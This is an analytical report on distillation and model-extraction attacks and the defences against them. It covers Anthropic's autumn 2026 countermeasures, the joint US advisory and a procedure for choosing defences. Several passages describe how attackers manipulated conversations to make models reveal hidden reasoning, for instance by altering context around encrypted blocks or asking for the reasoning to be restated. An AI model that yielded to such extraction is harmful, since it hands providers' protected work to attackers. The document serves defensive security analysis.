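These figures come from Anthropic's own records, and outsiders cannot check them. The company says it has high confidence in its attributions, which it based on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Anthropic also has commercial and political interests in the subject, and the same post uses the campaigns to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, but these interests are not a reason to dismiss the figures.

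The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what an attacker gained. Interconnects judges that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next large model and were probably the work of a small team, whereas Moonshot and MiniMax used Claude much more broadly. In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of collecting 28 million responses, a larger number than in the three earlier cases (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*).

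In April, the US government accused China of stealing AI secrets. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as methods of detecting and limiting distillation improve. This seems more plausible for future models than for existing ones, because a model keeps what it learned once training ends. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

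In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, named six companies in a joint advisory on distillation campaigns (2026), adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had already named. The agencies accused the six of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. None of the companies appears to have replied publicly to the advisory.

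The advisory lists many models that each company allegedly copied, but some of its dates do not fit. It places DeepSeek's copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet its list for DeepSeek includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The dates may be wrong rather than the accusation, but the error is a reason not to rely on the details.

According to the advisory, the companies reached American models directly, through cloud providers, and through services that combine many models behind one interface. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and when a provider blocked one path, software automatically switched to another. A query limit enforced by only one of these sellers would miss most of the traffic, so the agencies recommend that model developers, cloud companies and resellers compare records. They also suggest watching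 for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions used far more than one person could manage.

### Encrypted reasoning can still leak

The same month, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that attackers had targeted its models' hidden reasoning, starting in the first week of July. The attackers manipulated their conversations with the model so that it reproduced reasoning that was supposed to stay private. They did not break the encryption or get into a database.

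Encryption could not prevent this because the model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue a task, and it may repeat anything it can read. Encryption protects the data in storage and in transit, but, as with a secure enclave, something else has to protect the data while it is in use.

OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this. For a defender, who was behind the campaign matters less than the fact that the leak occurred through ordinary conversations, which a provider cannot simply switch off.

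### Should a service alter suspected attackers' answers?

The joint advisory recommends that AI companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, to reduce what the distillers gain. The advantage over a ban is that the attacker may not notice. A banned attacker can open another account within minutes, whereas one who receives slightly worse answers may keep paying for them and training on them for weeks. Even if the attacker eventually notices, it may be hard to work out which of several million saved answers are bad.

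There are good reasons to doubt that it would work well. In DistillGuard, replacing 30% of a model's answers with wrong ones barely reduced the student model's performance in mathematics. The advisory itself reports that the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An attacker could, for instance, ask several companies' models the same question and discard answers that disagree.

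Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers usually test a student model immediately after distillation. A real attacker would probably train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for solving problems. Some defences that looked effective before this stage failed after it. Enough of this training on problems with checkable answers can apparently correct the faults a student picked up from altered reasoning.

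The effect on honest customers is a stronger objection. Customers whose requests a filter mistakenly blocks know it and can complain, but those who get a subtly altered answer may ship faulty code or rely on a bad calculation without ever finding out. Even correct detection does not solve this, because proxy networks send unrelated customers' requests through the same accounts. Some of these people may be breaking the provider's rules by using a reseller, but that is a poor reason to give them misleading medical or legal information.

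A service could alter an answer without making it wrong, either by shortening the explanation or by rewriting the reasoning while keeping the conclusion correct, as Trace Rewriting does. An honest customer mistaken for an attacker would then lose some detail but still get an accurate answer. The evidence that such rewriting works on general requests is weak, but rewriting is easier to justify than returning false answers because mistakes do less harm. If a company deliberately returned false answers, all its customers would also have reason to doubt the answers they received.

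### Anthropic's defences in autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. The methods control access to model reasoning, block attempts to extract it and make repeated attempts expensive.

Anthropic concentrates on reasoning because it is the most valuable training material. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports the results of an Anthropic experiment. Student models trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. Those trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

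The 8.6-point gap is substantial, but its importance depends on what the student would have scored without any of Claude's reasoning, which 许 does not report. If that score were 60%, the summaries would still have provided more than half of the benefit of full reasoning (11.8 of 20.4 points). If it were 70%, they would have provided only 1.8 of 10.4 points, and withholding the full text would have removed most of the benefit.

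Anthropic calls its main access control preserved thinking. When a program holds a long conversation with Claude, the service returns the model's reasoning as an encrypted block, and the program sends the block back with its next message so that Claude can continue where it left off. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that attackers had found they could get Claude to reveal the reasoning by altering the conversation around the block. The service now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the service returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this, removes the block.

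On several models, a block also works only for the account that created it, or for a linked account in the same organisation. This makes bans more effective, because an attacker who loses an account can no longer keep extracting reasoning from its saved conversations by moving them to a new account. Older Claude models, which may have weaker safeguards, cannot read blocks from newer ones.

Anthropic first applied its check on altered conversations to new accounts, which are the most likely to belong to attackers. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check covers only accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Established customers therefore don't have to change their software, but older accounts become more valuable to attackers, who may already own some or be able to buy them. On the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every account.

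The second part of the defence is a pair of classifiers, programs that check requests in two stages and block attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports that the classifiers have stopped several new methods, including attempts to have Claude restate its reasoning in a different form. Their false-positive rate is below 0.1%, close to that of Anthropic's filters against biological weapons.

Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Charging makes the classifiers a stronger defence. For example, if they stop 99 out of 100 attempts and each attempt costs five cents, an attacker pays $5 for each success. If blocked attempts were free, each success would cost five cents plus the time spent on failed attempts. The effects of the two defences multiply in this case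 because both act on every attempt.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. To reach February's average of 670 exchanges in two hours, an account would have to send one every 11 seconds, and the joint advisory lists such a burst from a new account as a warning sign. Fast bans therefore push attackers to collect data more slowly across more accounts, which requires a steady supply of new identities.

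### What developers and the company pay

Preserved thinking affects honest developers because many have good reasons to edit a conversation. Their programs may shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools halfway through a task. Anthropic has added features that make some of these edits without breaking the check, but developers still have to rewrite their software to use them. Developers can avoid the error by letting the service drop the reasoning, but Claude then has to continue without it and may write many more tokens, which the developer pays for. When a conversation stays unaltered, the service can reuse more of its earlier computation, which makes answers cheaper and faster for customers.

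A false-positive rate below 0.1% is low for a single request, but a program working on its own may send hundreds. If the rate were exactly 0.1% per request and mistakes were independent, a task with 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. The charge for that request would usually be trivial, but an interruption two hours into the task might matter. The true rate may be much lower, and mistakes probably cluster on certain kinds of work, such as research into how models reason. Developers in those fields would then be wrongly blocked far more often than average.

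According to 许, Anthropic has also given up what it calls meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. It acknowledges that providers have an incentive to do nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. An attacker can also move to a less protected model. If that model is nearly as good, one company's defences may reduce the copying of its own model without slowing the attacker much.

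### What a fall of 90% to 99% can show

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. A fall that large is unlikely to be chance. It is good evidence that the methods Anthropic knew about have stopped working well, but weaker evidence about how much copying still goes on.

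A company can count only the attacks it notices, and a new defence may change which ones it notices. Suppose attackers used to collect 1,000 units of data, of which the company noticed 900. The new defence blocks the familiar methods, and some attackers switch to methods that are harder to spot. They now collect 300 units, of which the company notices 30. The company's count has fallen by 97%, although attackers are collecting only 70% less data.

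The cause of the fall is also hard to identify. The new rules for accounts took effect on 31 August and the charges on 24 September. The joint advisory appeared in September, and OpenAI exposed its campaign on the last day of that month. Attackers may have paused because of the publicity or switched to another company's models. Even if Anthropic's defences caused the whole fall, a single total does not show how much each one contributed. Another company would want to know this before copying the more expensive defences.

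The gradual introduction of preserved thinking offers a partial way to find out. On Opus 5.5, for instance, Anthropic could compare how much attackers extracted through accounts opened just before 31 August and through those opened just after. Attackers might move to the older accounts, which would exaggerate the difference, so Anthropic would also need to check the total extracted.

Even after a large reduction, the remaining data may still be useful to attackers. If the February campaigns had shrunk by 99%, the attackers would still have had about 160,000 exchanges, slightly more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. A 90% reduction would have left them with 1.6 million. Student models often learn most from the first part of a data set, so removing 90% of the data may remove much less than 90% of the benefit.

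Javaheri and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about guarding reasoning traces. They found that once a student model had also gone through reinforcement learning, simple attacks using data easily obtained from current services improved its reasoning as much as attacks that extract the full hidden traces. They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it lets an attacker approximately reconstruct the reasoning. If Anthropic tested its students straight after distillation, further training might shrink or eliminate the gap between 71.8% and 80.4%. Preserved thinking would then have blocked data that attackers no longer needed.

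Anthropic or an outside tester could settle much of this by running an extraction campaign of known size against the service. Comparing what the testers collected with what the company noticed would show how far its counts can be trusted. The testers could then train a student model on the collected data, continue with reinforcement learning, and measure how much the student had gained from Claude. Repeating the test with one defence switched off at a time would show which defences help enough to justify the burden they place on developers.

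## Choosing defences for a given deployment

Anthropic's defences suit a company that sells a language model through very many accounts. They would not help the maker of a medical scanner with a built-in model, and a company that sells a small image classifier could not afford them. Surveys and official guidance list many defences, but few explain how to choose between them.

### What surveys and official guidance recommend

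In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues call the range of defences fragmented and complex, and write that practitioners struggle to pick the right ones for their circumstances. They expect the choice to be hardest in high-stakes applications, where neither a leak nor a loss of accuracy is acceptable.

NIST covers the subject briefly in its March 2025 taxonomy, listing a few defences and warning that determined attackers can get around them. It also points out that extraction is often a step towards another attack, so a provider may need to prevent it even if nobody wants to sell a rival product. NIST repeats a finding by Jagielski and colleagues that making a functionally equivalent copy is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This could give false comfort, because the finding concerns the hardest cases, and attackers have recovered the parameters of many ordinary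 small networks.

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces the catalogue, includes logging and less informative answers among the defences against extraction. ATLAS suggests returning fewer results, rounding numbers, using broader classes (such as "gull" instead of the exact species) and randomised smoothing, which combines the model's answers to several noisy versions of an input. It also recommends query limits, partly to hinder attackers who train surrogate models.

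The most detailed advice on copying a model through queries is in OWASP's *Input threats*, a free guide from a non-profit software security group. OWASP recommends access control, rate limits, monitoring, and checks for clients whose queries cover the range of possible inputs too evenly. It concedes that copying is hard to prevent once a service allows heavy use, which may be innocent. SC Media reports that OWASP's advice on language models also includes adversarial training to detect extraction attempts. The evidence for adversarial training is poor, since it did little on its own in the RADEP tests.

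A report by the research organisation RAND (2024) deals mainly with theft of the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack and defined five levels of security. A company can decide which attackers it must withstand, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced governments, and aim for the level that matches.

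NIST, MITRE and OWASP agree on limiting and monitoring queries, but less about making answers coarser. NIST's short list omits this measure, and OWASP is inconsistent. It says that hiding confidence scores hinders model copying, among other attacks, but leaves the measure out of its list of controls for model copying. The experiments on bird and object classifiers suggest that it belongs on that list, at least for models with many classes.

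The agreement is also weaker than it looks, because these organisations draw on one another's work. RAND drew on NIST and MITRE, and OWASP cites both. NIST and Zhao and colleagues rely on published research, much of it the attack experiments described earlier. RAND's estimates of which attackers could carry out which attacks are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts sometimes disagreed sharply, and most commented on only a minority of the attacks. These estimates may be the best available evidence about secret government operations, but a provider can't use them to work out how many queries a surrogate needs.

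OWASP's *AI Security Overview* gives the fullest advice on choosing defences. It recommends weighing each control's cost against its effectiveness and the size of the risk, starting with the worst risks and the cheapest improvements. It suggests setting rate limits by estimating how many queries an attack needs and working out the delay. At one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week. OWASP considers that an organisation has done enough when it can transfer, avoid or accept every remaining risk. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover how a provider should compare two controls that act on different attack routes.

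### A procedure for choosing

The following procedure adds the cheapest-route rule and the experimental evidence to OWASP's advice.

1. Name the asset, and the harm that a copy would do.
2. List the routes that this deployment exposes. Include theft of the model file and building a similar model without the victim's help.
3. Estimate what the cheapest route would cost an attacker.
4. Remove outputs that no user needs, and estimate the cost again.
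5. Add the defence that most raises the cost of the cheapest route for each unit of harm to honest users.
6. Check that it does not conflict with the defences already in place.
7. Ask someone who knows all the defences to attack the system.
8. Return to step 3, and stop when the next defence would cost more than it saves.

The choice of defences depends on what the deployer needs to protect. A company worried about a rival product has to prevent others from building surrogate models. A bank with a fraud filter has to prevent faithful copies, which criminals could use to practise evading it. OWASP adds that a copied model can lose its protections against harmful uses, in which case much of the harm falls on the public. A model that is already public does not need defences against extraction.

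The list of an attacker's options should include building a similar model independently, because this limits the cost that any defence can impose. An attacker who can get an equally good model for $5,000 by paying people to label data, or for free by downloading an open one, never has to pay more than that for a usable model.

For step 5, let C be the cost of the cheapest route and H the harm that the defence does to honest users, both in dollars. The score is

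(C after the defence − C before it) / H

and the provider picks the defence with the highest score. Putting a price on harm takes some guesswork, but a rough price for a wrong answer or an hour's delay is better than leaving honest users out of the calculation. The provider should note its own expenses too, and for a small company it may be simplest to add them to H.

The rule undervalues individual defences when two attack routes cost about the same. If training a surrogate and stealing the file both cost $5,000, a defence against only one of them scores zero because the attacker can take the other route. The provider should then score the two defences together.

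The attack test in step 7 can only lower the estimate. If the testers get a copy for $800, the cheapest route costs at most $800, even if the estimate was higher. A failed test doesn't raise the estimate, because a better attacker might still succeed.

### An illustrative case

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company sells a classifier that recognises crop diseases in photographs. It charges one cent per answer and gives 10 million answers a year to honest customers. To train a copy, an attacker who already has suitable photographs needs $500 of computing and either 50,000 answers with probabilities or 100,000 with hard labels. Solving for the parameters would take hundreds of millions of queries. The model never leaves the company's servers.

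At first, the attacker pays $500 for answers and $500 for computing, or $1,000. The company finds that no customer uses the probabilities and removes them, which raises the cost to $1,500 at no harm to anyone. It then considers three further defences:

- Identity checks raise the price of a false account from nothing to $150, and each new account gets at most 5,000 answers a month. An attacker in a hurry needs 20 accounts. The checks cost new customers and the company $1,000 a year in time.
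- Query screening forces the attacker to hide among ordinary requests and use 150,000 queries. Investigating alarms costs $4,000 a year.
- Returning a wrong label 2% of the time doubles the number of queries to 200,000. Honest customers get 200,000 wrong answers a year, each of which costs them five cents on average, or $10,000 in total.

| Next defence | Attacker's cost | Increase | Yearly cost to customers and company | Increase per dollar |
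|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and quota | $4,500 | $3,000 | $1,000 | 3.0 |
| Query screening | $2,000 | $500 | $4,000 | 0.125 |
| Wrong labels | $2,500 | $1,000 | $10,000 | 0.1 |

The company adds the identity checks and recalculates. Extra queries now require extra accounts, so screening would raise the cost of the surrogate from $4,500 to $6,500. But the attacker could instead pay people ten cents per photograph to label 50,000 photographs, which comes to $5,500 with the computing. Screening would therefore add only $1,000 to the attacker's cost and would cost the company $4,000 a year, so the company adds no further defences.

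Suppose instead that criminals sell accounts that have already passed the checks for $5 each. Twenty accounts then cost $100, and the score for identity checks falls from 3.0 to 0.1. Screening now has the highest score, 0.125, but it still isn't worth its cost, and the company would do better to remove the probabilities and add no other defence.

The cost of labelling also affects the decision. If only a plant pathologist can recognise the diseases, at $2 a photograph, independent labelling costs $100,500 and no longer limits what the defences can achieve. With accounts at $150 again, screening adds the full $2,000 to the attacker's cost. Screening might then be worthwhile if a copy would seriously damage the company.

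An attacker who can wait ten months needs only two accounts at $150 each, so the identity checks add $300 to the cost of the attack instead of $3,000. A company can ignore such an attacker if it replaces its model every six months, but not if the model stays useful for years.

### A classification service

Most classification services should restrict their outputs before adding other defences. Returning only the label takes nothing away from customers who ignore the confidence scores, adds no delay and requires little engineering. It helps most when there are many classes.

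Some customers need confidence scores. OWASP makes an exception for uses such as medical decision support, where a doctor has to know how sure the model is, and suggests rounding the scores or adding noise. Rounding is better because the doctor knows the largest possible error and an attacker can't average the error away by repeating a query. Rounding also makes it harder to recover the parameters of small models. A provider could offer exact scores only to customers who ask for them and have passed an identity check.

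Identity checks and quotas come next, since per-account limits are weak when accounts are easy to open. OWASP also suggests limiting total use across all accounts, which an attacker can't get around by opening more accounts. However, an attacker who uses up the total also shuts out honest customers, so it is safer for the limit to trigger an alarm than to cut off access. OWASP warns against strict rate limits for emergency dispatch and fraud detection, where a delayed answer may be worthless. By contrast, a model that reads hospital scans under a doctor's supervision already has a natural limit on its queries.

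Mathematical hardening adds little protection to a large classifier that returns labels, and masking and shuffling add none. Deliberately wrong answers should be the last defence added, if they are used at all.

Screening queries creates a privacy risk that accuracy figures don't measure. To compare today's queries with last month's, the service must store last month's queries or numerical summaries of them. If the queries are medical photographs, the stored data might be worth more to a thief than the model.

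### A frontier language-model service

The first job is to close any path that reveals the weights directly, such as the combination of logit bias and log probabilities.

The provider should next guard against distillation, first by keeping reasoning traces private and tying them to an account, then by monitoring groups of accounts, using payment details and timing as well as the content of requests. How much keeping the traces private protects a model is still uncertain, given the doubts Javaheri and colleagues raised.

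Theft of the weights needs separate attention. An attacker who steals them gets all of the model's abilities, without the provider's monitoring, whereas distillation copies only some of those abilities. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. If a lab guards its interface but not its servers, attackers with the skills of a government may find it less expensive to steal the weights than to distil the model.

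RAND notes that frontier weights take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. For example, sending two terabytes over a connection limited to 10 megabits a second takes more than 18 days. Staff and programs that use the weights rarely need to read them in full, so RAND recommends interfaces that resist copying. The same approach doesn't work for a model's design, which an engineer can memorise. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND's follow-up about techniques and know-how, points out that a short conversation can reveal some of them.

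Hardening the parameters and masking the chips would add little, because both defend against attacks that nobody has shown to be practical at this scale. Poisoned answers harm customers more than they harm distillers. Watermarks have not reliably identified copies made by distillation.

These defences take up developers' time and reduce the provider's revenue. They can also conflict with privacy, because the records that the joint advisory recommends companies compare also describe honest customers. Sharing account identifiers and timing for suspected accounts, without the text of conversations, would limit the intrusion.

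### A model on a phone or embedded chip

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights and keeping them on secure servers, not on local devices. A company that sells a device with a model inside is already going against this advice, so it should first ask whether the whole model has to be on the device. It could ship a small model that handles common cases and keep the better one online. A thief would then get only the small model. The drawback is that difficult inputs leave the device, which adds delay, requires a connection and gives up some of the privacy that may have been the reason for running the model locally.

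If the model must stay on the device, the company should find out how easily someone could copy the file or read it from memory. Either attack is often easier than recording the device's power use. If so, the company should set up encrypted storage and a secure enclave before adding any side-channel countermeasure. The encryption key also has to be on the device, so ordinary software protection only delays an expert.

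On a small embedded chip, shuffling is the next choice, and masking makes sense mainly for a valuable model in an expensive product. On a phone, there is too little evidence to justify either defence before the model file is secure.

Query limits add little when the model runs on a device the attacker owns, because the attacker can disable the software that counts queries. Hard labels help only if the attacker has to use the official interface, because someone who can read the device's memory may see the scores before the software discards them.

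Companies can also reduce the value of what they ship. A chip that recognises the sound of a failing pump doesn't need a model that also recognises 50 other machines, and a narrower model is usually smaller and faster as well.

### A model shared by organisations that hide their data

Several hospitals might want to build a classifier together without showing one another their patients' records. Here, unlike in the other deployments, the likely attackers are the hospitals themselves or the company that runs the server, so hardening against outsiders does little to stop either.

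Under full encryption, as in the HE-OFT system by Kanpak and colleagues, the main controls are hard labels and a fixed allowance of queries. The allowance has to shrink as the group grows. Copying their four-class layer takes at least about 9,200 queries. If all members but one might cheat together, each member can have at most about 2,300 answers in a group of five and about 480 in a group of 20.

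An enclave would allow query screening, which full encryption rules out. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that trusted hardware can hide a calculation's inputs, program and results, revealing only what its designers choose. It can also issue a certificate showing which program produced an output. The hospitals could therefore agree on a program containing the classifier and a query screen. The screen would read each query inside the enclave and release only an alarm, and the certificate would stop the server's operator from secretly running a different program.

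This would probably be far faster than HE-OFT, but the hospitals would have to trust the chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the machine. A group that can't accept this could keep the encryption and ask the server for a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed calculation. Producing the proof would slow an already slow service, though checking it usually takes much less work than repeating the calculation, as Allen and colleagues note. They also caution that blockchains do not provide confidentiality by themselves, so a shared public ledger could not replace either method.

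If the members mainly want to keep patients' records confidential and the classifier has little commercial value, they could skip the strict query limit. They would still need to check that repeated queries can't expose the decryption key.

### The trade-offs side by side

| Deployment | Put first | Adds little | Accuracy and delay | Money and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification service | Labels or rounded scores; identity checks; quotas | Masking; hardening of large models | Labels unchanged; checks delay new customers | Low cost; screening requires stored queries |
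| Frontier language model | Closed interface leaks; private reasoning; group monitoring; secure weights | Hardening; poisoned answers | Answers unchanged; some wrongful blocks | High cost and lost sales; shared records expose customers |
| Phone or embedded chip | Smaller model; encrypted file; enclave; shuffling on small chips | Quotas; account monitoring | Smaller model may be less accurate; shuffling adds 4–13% to running time | Masking needs a larger chip; local use protects privacy |
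| Shared model, encrypted | Labels; pooled allowance; proof of the server's work | Content screening; altered scores | Some accuracy lost; minutes per answer | Heavy computing; strong privacy |
| Shared model, enclave | Certified program; labels; screen inside the enclave | Hardening | Probably much faster than encryption | Special hardware; privacy depends on the chip |

### Accepting the risk, or relying on contracts and tracing

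Accepting the risk is reasonable when the next defence costs more than it could save. Suppose the crop-disease company would lose $30,000 in sales to a copy and estimates a 10% chance of one each year. Its expected loss is $3,000 a year. Query screening at $4,000 a year would lose money even if it stopped every attack, whereas identity checks at $1,000 would pay for themselves if they prevented a third of attacks. The 10% is a guess, but screening would not be worth buying at any probability below about 13%.

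Accepting the risk is also reasonable when an open model does the same job nearly as well, or when the provider will replace the model before anyone could profit from a copy. OWASP mentions insurance as a way to transfer risk, and it might replace lost income, but the attacker would still have the copy.

Contracts work best when the provider knows its customers and can take them to court, as with hospitals in a shared project or a few industrial buyers of an embedded chip. The contract can ban copying, allow audits and set a penalty larger than the value of the model. It is much less useful against someone who opens an account with a false name or works in a country whose courts won't enforce it.

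Enforcing a contract requires evidence. OWASP considers watermarks good evidence when someone has stolen the model itself, but less effective against copying through queries, because the surrogate may never be trained on the inputs that carry the mark. Logs of each customer's queries are a useful addition, and OWASP describes a way to make them hard to dispute. The service signs a record of each input, output and model version, and an independent service adds the time. Such logs can prove that a customer collected 100,000 answers, but not that the customer trained a model on them. They also contain customers' data, so the provider should decide in advance how long to keep them.

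Contracts and tracing are not enough when a copy could endanger the public. A court can award damages years later, but nobody can recall weights that have spread online, and the people at risk are not parties to the contract. The provider should therefore count harm to outsiders as part of the loss. If it can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, it can restrict access to the model or not offer it at all.

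Accepted risks change over time. OWASP recommends retesting after any change to a model, its instructions or its detection thresholds. A new attack, a cheaper source of false accounts or the release of a good open model is an equally good reason to repeat the calculation.
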